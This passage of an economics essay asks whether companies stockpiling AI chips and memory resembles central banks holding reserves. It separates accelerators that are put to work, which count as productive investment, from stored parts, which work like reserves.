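The comparison may mislead because reserves are insurance, while compute is an input to production. Reserves protect a central bank even if it never spends them, and it accepts a low return in exchange. A company buys accelerators to train models and serve customers, so it gets nothing from a chip that never runs.

This is a good objection for installed chips. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a new data centre typically earns back its initial cost within a few quarters, and its owner can later move older chips to less demanding work. That payback time is plausible at 2026 prices, since a B200 rented around the clock at $6.75 an hour would bring in $40,000 in about eight months, before the data centre's other costs. Buying early therefore costs the owner little, while a central bank that swaps bonds for gold gives up interest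 every year.

Large purchases are therefore weaker evidence of fear in the chip market than in the gold market. A central bank can decide that it has enough reserves for an emergency and stop buying, while a company has reason to keep buying as long as chips pay for themselves.

The objection is much weaker for parts that a company stockpiles. Huawei's stock of Intel processors and the HBM that Chinese companies bought in late 2024 earned nothing until someone used them. Their owners had paid for protection against a supply interruption, much as a central bank does when it holds reserves. Reserves also support production more than the objection implies, because a country that cannot pay for imported fuel or machinery will produce less.

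If a company stores extra chips when supplies are normal, it is holding a reserve, and it is reasonable to apply the evidence from central banks. A company that runs the extra chips is investing in production, more like a manufacturer that builds a factory earlier than planned. Companies seem to run most of their extra accelerators, but they more often store memory and spare parts.
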